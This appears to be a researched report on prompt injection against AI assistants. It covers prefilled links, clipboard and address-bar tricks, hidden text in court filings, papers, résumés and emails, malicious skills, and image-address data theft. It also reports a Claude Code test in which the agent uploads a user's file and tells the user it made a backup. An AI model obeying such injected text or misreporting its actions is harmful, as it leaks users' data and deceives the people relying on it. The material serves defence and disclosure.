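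SearchLeak also shows how confusing real addresses can be. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes the attack as a click on a microsoft.com link, but the address Varonis printed was at m365.cloud.microsoft. Both domains are genuine, though a careful person who expects "microsoft.com" might trust the second less than a good fake.

Luz's team found that a criminal could have placed a Google ad showing a real claude.com address. Anyone who clicked it would have gone through claude.com to the prefilled link with the hidden instructions. Oasis Security says Anthropic has since dealt with this too.

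Hovering over a link is more useful if the user reads past the domain to the rest of the address. The promotional prompts in Microsoft's study are fairly easy to spot this way, because words such as "remember" and "trusted source" remain readable among the codes for spaces. But most advice about links teaches people to look at the domain, so they may not know that the end of the address matters. Even the full address may not show the whole attack. The Reprompt link contained only the first instructions, and the server supplied the rest later. Varonis also mentions QR codes as a way to deliver a CoSnitch link, and someone scanning a code with a phone can't hover to check the address.

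Varonis tells users to read a prefilled prompt before running it. This is good advice when the assistant waits for the user to submit the prompt, but it would not have helped against Varonis' own three attacks, in which the prompt ran as soon as the page opened.

Microsoft's other main suggestion is to review the assistant's saved memories periodically, delete anything unfamiliar, and consider clearing them all after clicking a questionable link. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* also recommends regular checks. Deleting a memory planted by a "Summarize with AI" button stops it from influencing later answers, but it doesn't recover data that has already been stolen.

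Reviewing the memory also depends on the user recognising a false entry. Microsoft admits that people who suspected a problem "wouldn't know how to check or fix it", and the entry in its own demonstration looked like a normal preference. Clearing the whole memory is more reliable, but the user loses the useful entries too. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give its sources. This may reveal the planted entry, but the assistant is still using the same memory when it answers.

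Users who only want a summary can take the simpler precaution of opening the assistant themselves, typing the request and adding the page's address. This takes a few seconds longer than clicking the website's button, but the website no longer writes the request. The page may still contain injected instructions.

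## Pasting copied text and borrowed prompts

A reader who distrusts a website's "Summarize with AI" button can copy the article and paste it into an assistant instead, but the website may still be able to add something to the message. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, by the software engineer Roman Samoilenko, showed in 2023 how a web page can insert an instruction into whatever a visitor copies. The visitor then pastes the instruction into ChatGPT along with the passage they wanted. This is an example of what Greshake and colleagues called a user-driven injection.

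### How the copied text can differ from the selected text

When a user copies something from a web page, the browser notifies the page, and a script on the page can then change what goes on the clipboard. Samoilenko's script added a sentence to the copied text, while the highlighted passage on the screen looked the same. Browsers allow this because it has ordinary uses, such as adding a credit line to a quotation.

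A page's author can also add an instruction to copied text without using a script. If the instruction is hidden inside the article, for example in white type, anyone who selects and copies the whole article copies it too. Unlike with Repossi's Word report, the user then has a chance to notice the instruction after pasting, because a plain message box shows all the text in the same colour and size.

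Samoilenko thinks very few people look carefully at what they paste. He has no figures for this, but it is plausible because people have little reason to reread a passage they have just selected, and a message box shows only part of a long one. In one of his examples, a harmless text about raccoons contained an instruction in the middle to add the numbers from 1 to 10 to the answer, and ChatGPT followed it.

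In the full attack, the added text stole data by telling ChatGPT to end its answer with a transparent image, one pixel wide, whose address contained part of the conversation. A longer version told ChatGPT to do this in every later answer without commenting on it, so the attacker's server received each new message the user typed in that chat.

Samoilenko reported that the same text worked only some of the time. He found it fairly easy to get ChatGPT to send the user's earlier messages or code, but very difficult to get it to send passwords. He tested only the March 2023 version of ChatGPT and published no success rate.

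According to Willison (2023), OpenAI added its check on images in December 2023, eight months after the attack became public. Web pages can still change what people copy, and preventing that is up to browsers, not OpenAI. Attackers can also extract data without images. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a February 2026 test in which a chatbot based on ChatGPT 5.2 sent a user's date of birth to the researchers' server as part of a web address. The instruction came from a page the user had asked the chatbot to summarise, so the test doesn't show that pasting the instruction would have worked.

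### The Atlas address bar

Samoilenko's victim knew the text was going to an assistant, but a user of OpenAI's Atlas browser could unknowingly give ChatGPT a command while trying to visit a website.

OpenAI's Atlas browser had a single box for web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025), a report for the security company NeuralTrust, described a string that began like a web address and ended with an instruction, its words joined by plus signs. The address contained a deliberate mistake, and SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say* explains that an extra space after the first slash was enough to stop the browser from recognising it. Many browsers would then have searched the web for the text, but Atlas passed it to ChatGPT as a request from the user. In Jordà's demonstration, ChatGPT followed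 the instruction and opened NeuralTrust's website.

An attacker could put such a string behind a "Copy link" button, so the user wouldn't see it until they pasted it. Even then, a user who checked only the start of the address would see a plausible domain.

Opening a website is a modest result, since an ordinary link can do the same. Jordà's more alarming example, in which the string tells ChatGPT to delete the user's Excel files from Google Drive, was hypothetical. He argued that requests from the address bar may face fewer safety checks than text from web pages, but did not measure this. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, the company trained ChatGPT to ask before many important actions, so it might have asked before deleting the files. At launch, only some subscribers could let ChatGPT act for them in the browser.

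NeuralTrust found the flaw on 24 October 2025, three days after Atlas came out, and published it the same day, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Is Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* also reports. This left OpenAI no time to fix it first. OpenAI's release notes up to 10 March 2026 do not mention a fix, though some entries list only "bug fixes". In November 2025 OpenAI let users make Google the default search engine, and in January 2026 it added a mode that chose between Google and ChatGPT. Either change might have affected where Atlas sent a faulty address, but OpenAI did not present them as security measures.

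It remains unclear whether OpenAI ever fixed the flaw. OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and that its browsing features would move into ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming assistant.

Fortune (2025) reported that a user had demonstrated an attack with buttons that secretly copied text to the clipboard. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT its own clipboard for tasks in Atlas, separate from the user's. A button that ChatGPT clicked could then no longer replace what the user had copied, although a button that the user clicked still could.

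Jordà mainly recommended rejecting a faulty address instead of treating it as a request, and making users choose between visiting a site and asking ChatGPT. This fix is practical for an address bar because web addresses follow strict rules that software can check, but ordinary messages to an assistant have no such rules.

### Prompts that promise a good result

Some people paste a stranger's instructions on purpose. Websites and social media offer ready-made prompts for tasks such as improving a CV, and a user may copy one without understanding what every line does.

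Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Imprompter*, showed that a prompt nobody can read can still steal data. They imagined a job applicant called Alice who finds a prompt for polishing cover letters on a site such as PromptBase. The prompt looks like a jumble of English, other languages and punctuation. She runs it with her letter in LeChat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, and gets an empty answer. She assumes the prompt doesn't work and tries another. But her browser has loaded an invisible image from an address containing her name and contact details.

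To make such prompts, the researchers started with a readable instruction to steal data. A program then repeatedly replaced parts of it, searching for versions that had the same effect on a model but looked less like normal language. This required access to the model's internal numbers, so the researchers used models whose developers had published those numbers. They then tried the resulting prompts on commercial assistants built on similar models.

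The LeChat test used 25 real conversations about job, visa and other applications, with invented personal details replacing the redacted ones. The unreadable prompt produced a correctly formed image address in all 25. About 70% of the items in those addresses were personal details, and an address contained on average 41% of the personal details in its conversation. A readable version of the prompt produced a correctly formed address in only 44% of the conversations. The Chinese assistant ChatGLM was also vulnerable, although one of the two unreadable prompts tested on it to extract personal details obtained nothing useful.

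Mistral fixed the problem on 13 September 2024, four days after the researchers reported it, by no longer displaying images from outside addresses. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the fix worked. ChatGLM's developers had only begun work on the problem when the paper came out in October. The researchers did not test ChatGPT, and they warn that the method may not work on products without a similar public model.

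They also didn't test whether anyone would paste such a prompt. Willison explains that people may be easier to trick if they can't see that the prompt is meant to steal their data. But a jumble of scripts could put them off. An attacker might do better with a long, sensible prompt in plain English that contains one harmful line, since people who collect prompts are used to long ones.

Real-world harm from borrowed prompts is poorly documented. Fu and colleagues thought malicious prompts would probably spread the way malware does, but they reported no victims. The better-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve people pasting text from an AI chat into their own computers. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes a shared ChatGPT conversation disguised as an installation guide for Atlas. It told Mac users to copy a line into Terminal, a program that runs typed commands, and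 the line downloaded malware. Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Abuse ChatGPT Chats to Host Fake Outage Page, Deliver Malware* (2026) reports a similar trick with a shared Claude chat disguised as Apple Support's guide to installing Claude Code.

Like the fake ChatGPT pages described earlier, these campaigns are not prompt injections. They may help explain why malicious prompts are hard to find, because a Terminal command can give an attacker far more than a prompt can.

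### What browser makers did about self-XSS

Browser makers have dealt with a similar problem called self-XSS (self cross-site scripting). A scammer promises the victim a reward, or a way into someone else's account, for pasting code into their own browser. The code runs on a site where the victim is logged in and can take over the victim's account.

Scammers first had people paste the code into the address bar. When browser makers made that difficult, scammers turned to the console, a tool programmers use to run code on the page they have open. Facebook and other sites responded by displaying a warning in it. In 2014 a contributor to Mozilla's bug tracker suggested that Firefox stop first-time users from pasting into the console, or at least warn them.

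Chrome now does this too. Chrome for Developers' *How Chrome DevTools helps to defend against self-XSS attacks* explains that the browser blocks the paste and shows a warning if the user has run fewer than five commands in the console. The user has to type "allow pasting" to continue. Google turned this warning on by default in Chrome 120, according to Chrome for Developers.

Borrowed prompts are the closest match to self-XSS. In both cases, a stranger offers something useful, and the victim pastes in text that can use the victim's access. A warning beside prompts from public collections might therefore make sense.

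The comparison is weaker for ordinary pasting. Most people never open a browser's console, so a barrier there inconveniences few of them, and a short command history is a reasonable sign of inexperience. But people paste text into assistants all the time, so a warning at every paste would soon become a nuisance. Someone who has pasted text a thousand times is also no better protected against Samoilenko's trick than a beginner.

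Chrome's advice is also hard to apply to AI assistants. It tells people to paste only code they understand and have reviewed, but people often paste a contract or an error message into an assistant because they don't understand it. Code pasted into a console is also always a command, whereas text pasted into an assistant may be a command or something to read.

One participant in a Mozilla discussion argued that nobody could blame Firefox if users ignored the warning and blindly followed a stranger's instructions. That argument is weaker for someone who only copied a paragraph about raccoons. Samoilenko agreed that users are responsible for checking what they paste, but thought the trick was so easy that others had to deal with it too.

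### Why pasted text is hard to defend against

When an assistant opens a web page, its software can label the text as coming from outside. The software can also recognise a prompt that arrived through a prefilled link. But a plain-text paste carries no record of who wrote it or which page it came from, so an outsider's sentence looks the same to the model as one the user typed. Few users would think to add the quotation marks that matter under OpenAI's *Model Spec*.

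A website can detect when a user pastes text, so a provider could label pasted text for the model. Jordà suggested similar labels for Atlas, to separate typed words from those taken from an address. But a label for pasted text would not identify its author. The text could be a stranger's article or instructions the user wrote and saved in a file. If the assistant treated all pasted text only as reading material, it would ignore those saved instructions.

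A borrowed prompt would be a problem even if the assistant knew who had written it, because the user wants the assistant to follow all of the outsider's instructions except the one line the user would have refused if they had understood it.

Filtering out strange-looking text is not reliable either. Fu and colleagues point out that some harmless prompts look like gibberish, and that an attack can be written to look more normal. Mistral's fix stopped LeChat from sending data out through an image, which did not require recognising bad prompts. LeChat could still follow such a prompt.

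Users can also limit what a pasted instruction could reach. Samoilenko advises looking quickly over the pasted text and keeping sensitive data out of the chat. A quick look may be enough for a paragraph but not for forty pages. A borrowed prompt is safer in a new chat with no private details and with email and other accounts disconnected. The prompt may still reach the assistant's saved memories unless the user turns those off too.

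## Opening shared files: court papers, manuscripts and work documents

A user who pastes a document into a message box may notice an instruction hidden in white type, but one who uploads the file usually can't, because the software extracts the text out of sight. In the documented cases, the people who hid instructions in files wanted either the user's data or a favourable judgement on something they had submitted, such as a lawsuit, a research paper or a job application.

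### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In October 2025 Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued a weight-loss surgery company in a Connecticut state court. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that his claims included privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for default, which asks a court to rule against a party that has failed to respond properly. The clerk had already denied an earlier one. Elliott had added text in white three-point type near the top of the new motion and again at the end, instructing any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the motion and to treat the clerk's denial as an error to correct in his favour. A second filing that day contained a shorter version of the instructions.

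The hidden text did not specify whose AI it was for, but Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes Judge Walter Spader Jr.'s view that the likely targets were the court, its staff and the opposing lawyers. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, and Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. The company's lawyers were therefore the most likely to pass the hidden text to an AI. Brendan Palfreyman, a lawyer who drew public attention to the case, writes in Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) that lawyers now routinely run the other side's documents through AI.

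Palfreyman writes that Spader found the text after noticing odd stretches of white space in two of Elliott's filings while working through the case on paper. 404 Media credits someone working for the court with the discovery. The discovery was partly due to Elliott's clumsiness, since his instruction was long enough to leave a visible gap. A shorter one in smaller type, like Repossi's, would have left a much smaller gap.

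On 31 July the court warned Elliott about concealed text and ordered him to explain himself at a hearing on 4 August. He kept hiding things in his filings. On the morning of the hearing he hid the message "hi :) i hope yo ucant ..." in one and a link to a SpongeBob video in another. These additions made his explanation harder to believe, although they were not injected instructions.

Elliott said he had been auditing the court. Some of his motions had come back with only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading them. He said the later messages were jokes. He told 404 Media that his instruction could have had only two results: no AI would read it, or one would and so confirm that the court was using AI. He left out the possibility that an AI would obey it. A harmless telltale word, like the ones some website owners use to detect AI visitors, would have been enough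 for an audit, but Elliott asked for agreement. Spader did not believe him, and pointed out that he could have addressed the court's possible use of AI in visible text.

On 6 August Spader took away Elliott's right to file documents electronically, so Elliott must now bring them to the clerk's office on paper. His lawsuit continues, and he may still use AI to help write filings if he checks the results. Spader compared the hidden text to a private conversation with a judge, which the other side can't hear or answer. He thought the attempt deserved a sanction even though it had no effect on any ruling. Connecticut's recently adopted court rule on AI dealt with errors in what an AI produces, so Spader relied on the older duty to be honest with the court.

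The sanction also works against this trick, because white text disappears when printed on white paper. Elliott objected that light grey text might survive printing and scanning. He may be right, but an attentive reader could then see the text too.

404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT answered that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This is only one test, and a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence. ChatGPT mentioned the hidden text only when asked, so a lawyer who wanted a quick opinion on the motion might never have learned about it.

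### The Brazilian petition and the cases that followed

Spader found no American precedent and relied partly on a Brazilian decision, which he translated with Google's Gemini. That decision repeats the hidden command to AI at the centre of the case. A filter that rejected every document containing such a command would have blocked this legitimate translation.

The Brazilian case came from Parauapebas, a town in Pará state. A machine operator had sued the owner of the farm where he worked, seeking overtime and other payments. His two lawyers added white text on a white background to the petition, instructing any AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other orders it received.

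The labour courts use an AI system called Galileu to analyse filings and prepare drafts. In this case, the court itself passed the hidden command to Galileu, which worked as intended. According to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, the system raised an alert and stopped processing the suspicious text. The court then changed the text colour to make the command visible, as *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) describes, and the judge decided how to respond.

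The judge thought the lawyers were targeting either the court's AI or the employer's. The lawyers denied trying to influence any judge. They say in O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA* that the command was meant for the employer's lawyers, in case those lawyers used AI to write the defence, and that they were protecting their client "from AI itself". The command's wording supports their claim about the target, because the defendant, not the judge, contests a petition. But it is a poor excuse, since it amounts to admitting that they tried to sabotage the other side's defence.

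The employer never answered the claim, according to the Mato Grosso bar association (OAB-MT), so there was no defence to sabotage, and the worker won part of what he had asked for. The judge found no concrete harm to the proceedings but fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, half the legal maximum. Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* gives the fine as R$84,250.08. The judge did not punish the client, who had no part in writing the petition.

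The Pará bar association also suspended both lawyers for 30 days. One of them later said that she was a former partner of the other, worked in different areas of law and had not seen the case file before the judgment. The two had said in their joint statement that they would appeal.

The judgment dates from 12 May 2026, and more cases soon followed. *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (Correio Braziliense, 2026) reports that the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), one of Brazil's highest courts, asked for a police inquiry on 20 May after its technicians found hidden commands in petitions. The court said that its AI system had blocked them. *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reports that a Supreme Court justice fined a lawyer R$5,000 for prompt injection in a criminal case. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40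 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports that the STJ had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by 11 November. That count includes only commands the court noticed, so it is little help in estimating how many got past its defences.

CIJMG, an advisory centre for judges in the state of Minas Gerais, published *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026) a week before the Parauapebas judgment. It warns that instructions can be hidden not only in white text but also in places such as zero-width characters, a file's metadata, image captions and bibliographies. Its main advice is to use AI only for limited jobs such as summarising, and to have a person read everything the AI produces.

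The guidance also offers judges a defensive prompt to use when they ask an AI for a draft. The prompt tells the AI to ignore any instructions from the parties and to report who inserted them, where they are and whether it obeyed them. This is sensible, although the prompt is just more text for the model to weigh against the hidden command. But the prompt also tells the AI to draft a passage condemning the party responsible and imposing the maximum fine, which is hard to reconcile with the same document's rule that AI must never weigh evidence or decide a case.

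The defensive prompt also rests on the assumption that whoever filed a document knew what was in it. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, points out that a solicitor could receive a document from a client or someone else and pass it on without knowing about the hidden text. The solicitor would then be a carrier too, but the AI would report them as the culprit. CIJMG does advise judges to ask the party whether a filing contains a hidden prompt before imposing a fine, which would at least give an innocent lawyer a chance to explain.

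Smith agrees with Palfreyman that the opposing lawyer is the person most likely to give a court document to an AI. But he thinks people can easily exaggerate the danger during disclosure, when each side hands over relevant documents. Most of those documents date from before the dispute, when nobody had a reason to write instructions for a lawyer's software. The risk is greater in documents people write once they expect a lawsuit.

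### Manuscripts with orders to the reviewer

Researchers had tried the same trick a year earlier. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it, and some reviewers now leave much of the work to a chatbot. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found hidden prompts in 17 papers that their authors had posted online before publication, most of them in computer science. The lead authors came from 14 institutions, including Waseda, KAIST, Peking University and Columbia. The prompts, typically requests for a positive review with no criticism, were one to three sentences long and in white or extremely small type. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* quotes Nikkei Asia's report.

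Zhicheng Lin later identified 18 such manuscripts in a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*. According to the trade publication Search Engine Journal, he sorted the prompts into four types, ranging from blunt commands to detailed evaluation frameworks. The frameworks look like genuine criteria for judging a paper but are meant to produce a favourable review. They are probably the most dangerous type, because criteria fit naturally with a request for a review, and a person who found the hidden text might mistake it for part of a journal's form.

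One author defended the prompts as honeypots, meaning traps for reviewers secretly using AI. Lin rejected this because the prompts consistently served the authors' interests. Someone who wanted to catch such reviewers could have told the AI not to review the paper. Elliott's "audit" has the same weakness.

Some researchers hid instructions in eighteen manuscripts, but the manuscripts alone don't show whether the instructions worked. Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin tested this in a study published in *Scientometrics* in July 2026. They planted hidden instructions in 100 real papers and gave the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini. They varied the type of instruction and its position in the paper, and ran each test five times. Instructions to write a positive review succeeded more than 98% of the time on both systems, according to Search Engine Journal.

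This rate is far higher than those Khodayari and colleagues found for injections from real web pages, which closed commercial models almost never followed. One likely reason is that the instruction fits the user's request. Most of the web injections told the model to abandon its task, but a model told to be positive can still write the review the user wanted. Chang and colleagues treat the difference between attacks that disrupt the user's task and attacks that preserve it as a basic one. Another possible reason is that the Turin researchers wrote their instructions for the experiment, whereas many website owners had copied a stock phrase.

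The 98% figure measures what the chatbots wrote, not the share of bad papers that could get accepted this way. A reviewer may rewrite the chatbot's text, the other reviewers may disagree, and an editor makes the final decision. Still, a reviewer who hasn't read the paper has little reason to question a confident, well-written review of it.

### Résumés

Job applicants have a similar motive, and many employers openly use software to sort applications. In July 2026 Ya'el Courtney, a researcher at Stanford, found hidden prompts in several applications for a laboratory job. The prompts were in white 2.25-point type and told the AI to advance the candidate. Some also told it not to mention the instruction, so if they had worked, the AI would have favored the candidate without revealing why.

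Mohan Zhang and colleagues measured how common this is in 196,682 real résumés that the recruitment company hireEZ had collected over several years. About 1% contained what they class as hidden prompt injections (1.19% in one set and 0.91% in the other). The share has risen in recent years, and the researchers consider their figures conservative.

However, more than 90% of these contained no instruction, according to Search Engine Journal. They were blocks of hidden keywords, similar to the ones website owners once used to rise in search results. Such a block may well mislead a model about what the candidate can do, but it isn't an instruction, so at most about 200 of the résumés contained an injected instruction. The 1% figure is therefore a good measure of how many applicants try to influence the software with hidden text, but it overstates how many try to give it instructions.

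### When the carrier is also at fault

A recruiter who runs a résumé through approved software has done nothing wrong, and neither has a court clerk who uses Galileu. But a peer reviewer who uses an assistant may be breaking rules, because many journals and conferences restrict or forbid AI in reviews. Manuscripts are also usually confidential, so uploading one to a public chatbot can itself be a breach. A reviewer who breaks these rules and receives a slanted review has been deceived, but should not have given the paper to an assistant.

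The honeypot defence holds that a hidden prompt can only affect a reviewer who is already cheating, so an honest reviewer has nothing to fear. But the prompt mostly harms other people. The editor gets bad advice, and honest authors compete with a paper that has an unfair advantage. The reviewer may even save an afternoon's work. The reviewer's misconduct adds to the author's rather than cancelling it, since neither would have produced the false review alone.

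The reviewer's misconduct also makes the attack harder to discover. A lawyer who finds hidden text in an opponent's motion will want to tell the judge at once, but a reviewer who notices something odd in ChatGPT's answer may have to admit to using ChatGPT in order to report it. A strict ban on such use could therefore keep some of these prompts secret. Journals could reduce the problem by checking submissions for hidden text before sending them out, which does not depend on reviewers' honesty.

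### Work documents that take the user's data

Hidden text in a work document can do more damage when the assistant has access to other files. In August 2025 researchers from the security company Zenity demonstrated this with ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as Google Drive. They prepared a document that looked like meeting notes and hid about 300 words in it, in white type at font size 1. When the user asked ChatGPT to summarise the meeting, it read hidden instructions to search the user's Drive instead for API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to online services.

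ChatGPT then sent the keys out in an image address, as in Samoilenko's attack. The researchers got past OpenAI's check on such addresses by using one on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. An image address can hold only limited text, so the method suits passwords better than whole documents.

Anyone who knew the victim's email address could share the document with them through Google Drive, so the victim did not have to upload it. ChatGPT might then find it there during a search. OpenAI blocked the technique after Zenity reported it.

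In January 2026 PromptArmor, another security company, showed how an attacker could steal a whole file through Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work that can read and change files in a folder the user selects. Anthropic had released a preview of Cowork two days earlier. In the demonstration, the folder contained confidential property documents. The user added a file found online that was presented as a skill, a set of instructions for a particular kind of task, and asked Cowork to use it to analyse the property documents. The file contained a hidden instruction to upload one of those documents to the attacker.

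Cowork ran commands in a closed environment that blocked connections to almost every outside address but allowed them to Anthropic's servers, where customers can store files. The hidden instruction supplied the attacker's API key, so Claude uploaded a loan document to the attacker's Anthropic account. Nobody had to approve the upload. It looked like ordinary traffic to a trusted company, as the SearchLeak request to Bing did, so the network filter didn't block it. The flaw was still unfixed when PromptArmor published its report.

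Both companies sell security products, and they showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeed. The Cowork user also took a greater risk than someone opening a colleague's report, because a skill is a file meant to give the assistant instructions.

### Why a skill needs no hidden text

*Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025) explains why skills are a convenient target. A skill is a folder containing a text file that explains how to do a task, and sometimes small programs to help. Claude reads each skill's name and description when it starts, and the rest when the skill seems relevant. Anyone can write a skill and offer it on an online marketplace.

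A defence that looks for instructions among data can't work on a skill, since every line of it is an instruction. As with a borrowed prompt, the user wants Claude to follow nearly all of them. But a skill may be much longer than a prompt and can refer to programs in other files, so far fewer people will read all of it.

The researchers took a PowerPoint-editing skill published by Anthropic and added a visible line with an instruction to make a backup after each edit by running a program in the same folder. The program actually uploaded the presentation to an outside server. When they asked Claude Code to change a slide, it edited the slide, ran the program and reported that it had made a backup. This was a covert success because Claude's summary gave the user no reason to suspect anything, though the program's name had probably misled Claude too.

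### How an earlier approval covers the upload

Claude Code asks for permission, but in this experiment it asked too early. It first asked to use the skill, then asked twice to run Python code. The requests were reasonable because editing a presentation usually requires a few lines of code. The researchers chose the option to allow the action and not be asked again.

The upload program was also written in Python, so the earlier approval usually covered it, and Claude uploaded the presentation without the user being asked again. The user had approved running Python, probably thinking of it as permission to edit slides, but the software did not record that purpose. It could detect that Claude was about to run Python again, but not that this program would send the user's work to a stranger.

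The attack depends on the user choosing "Don't ask again" and not reading every file in the skill. Both are easy to imagine, and the option exists because people tire of answering the same question. A user who approved each command separately would have had one more chance to stop the upload, but they would have seen a request to run a backup program, which sounds sensible.

The other two attacks also relied on earlier permission, though less obviously. The victim in Zenity's attack had connected Google Drive so that ChatGPT could search it, and the victim in PromptArmor's had given Cowork a folder to work in. Both permissions were sensible when granted, but neither product tied them to the task the user had in mind, so they still applied when the assistant followed instructions in a stranger's document.

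A narrower approval would specify where data may go as well as which command may run. The Claude website offered some of this protection. When Schmotz and colleagues tried the same skill there, the site blocked it from sending data out, because programs could connect only to services that supply software packages. The researchers then changed the skill so that Claude's answer ended with a link containing a password from the last slide. The password would leak only if the user clicked the link. This is safer than an automatic upload but not a complete fix, and Schmotz and colleagues do not report one. They advise people to use only verified skills.

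### A biased answer or a misused permission

The hidden text in the motion, the manuscripts and the résumés could work even if the assistant had access only to the file, because the attack required only that someone believe the biased answer. The user can still check that answer against the document before relying on it. A judge who reads the whole petition, or a reviewer who reads the paper, has a good chance of catching the error even without finding the hidden text.

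Reading the answer carefully would not have protected the victims in the attacks that Zenity and PromptArmor described, because the attacks targeted their files, not the answer. The assistant was another example of Hardy's confused deputy, since it used the user's permissions for an attacker's purpose.

Chang and colleagues make a similar distinction between instructions that only change the content of an answer and instructions that change which tools an assistant uses. The two kinds need different defences. Blocking outside connections can stop an assistant from sending a file out, but not from writing a flattering review. Having a person check every draft protects a court's judgment, but not the confidential files an assistant can reach while preparing the draft. CIJMG recommends that its courts use filters that strip hidden text from documents. These would help against both kinds of instruction,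 but not against a skill whose harmful line is visible.

If a lawyer asks an assistant with access to the firm's client files to summarise a document from the other side, hidden instructions in the document could make the assistant slant the summary and search the files for the firm's strategy. None of the known court cases went that far. The lawyer can reduce these risks by opening the document in a separate session without access to the firm's files, and by reading it before relying on the summary.

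## Summarizing and forwarding email

Anyone who knows an email address can send text to its owner's inbox, and the owner may ask an assistant to summarise the inbox rather than read it themselves. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given AI agents access to their email, a larger share than for web browsers, messaging apps or cloud storage.

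### One email for two readers

On 7 October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose emails contained a lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample email looked like ordinary internal mail. It listed the same mailbox as sender and recipient, came from a public-sector domain and had a spam score that marked it as trustworthy. The lure was a password-protected attachment, which security software has trouble inspecting, and the message included the password. Opening the attachment would have led to malware or a stolen password.

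The hidden instructions gave the attacker a second chance to reach a recipient who had overlooked the email. An assistant summarising the inbox might present it as legitimate or urgent, and the recipient might then go back and open it.

Barracuda observed the emails but only predicted what an assistant would do with them. Infosecurity Magazine mentions no assistant that followed the instructions and no victim, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text telling the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Infosecurity Magazine lists this among "real-world examples" but gives no date, sender or loss, so it is safer to treat it as an illustration. The scenario is plausible because suppliers do change banks, and a finance clerk may act on a list of tasks without opening every email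 it is based on.

Hidden text is common in phishing emails, but most of it seems to have a purpose other than instructing AI assistants. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that Barracuda found more than a million emails with harmless hidden text meant to get them past spam filters. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, researchers from Sublime Security describe phishing emails padded with an Adidas newsletter or an entire romance novel, though they had not seen the trick work. Because this kind of text contains no instructions for an assistant, Barracuda's count doesn't measure how common injected instructions are.

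Darktrace reported in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) that prompt injection had only a handful of known victims. Darktrace sells email security, so it has little reason to understate the threat.

### Whether the assistant obeys

In July 2025 the researcher Marco Figueroa showed that an attacker could insert a false security alert into Gmail's summaries, much like the notices in ChatGPhish. He published the attack on 0din, a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI products. The email contained instructions in white, zero-size text for Google's assistant, Gemini, to warn the user about a compromised account and give a phone number to call. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) reports that another researcher got the trick to work five days later, but that summary began by mentioning a hidden warning in the email's signature.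 Google said it had seen no real attacks of this kind, and described a general effort to strengthen Gemini rather than a fix for this trick.

In Permiso's tests in March 2026, Copilot sometimes ignored or refused the attacker's instructions. Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026) reports that the outcome depended on whether the user asked for a summary in Outlook, in the Copilot pane beside it or in Teams, where Copilot was most susceptible. The article describes the available precautions as ways to reduce the risk, not eliminate it.

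In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney measured the effect in August 2026 for the security company Forcepoint. He built a simple email summariser on a small Claude model and gave it two emails that looked almost identical in Outlook. One contained 472 hidden characters, nearly half the text the model received. In all ten runs, the summary of that email gave a false date and an invoice amount more than five times the real one. None of the ten summaries mentioned the hidden text or any contradiction.

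The ten runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because Gibney used one email and one model and set the model's randomness to zero, so he was running nearly the same test each time. He also deliberately left out every recommended safeguard. The experiment shows what happens when a developer does nothing about prompt injection, which may well describe some companies' homemade tools, but not how a commercial product would behave.

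*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public contest that had the opposite result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a secret. Nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts, although the volume of mail got the assistant's Google account suspended. Irarrázaval had given the assistant a short list of rules, including never to reveal passwords or run commands because of something in an email.

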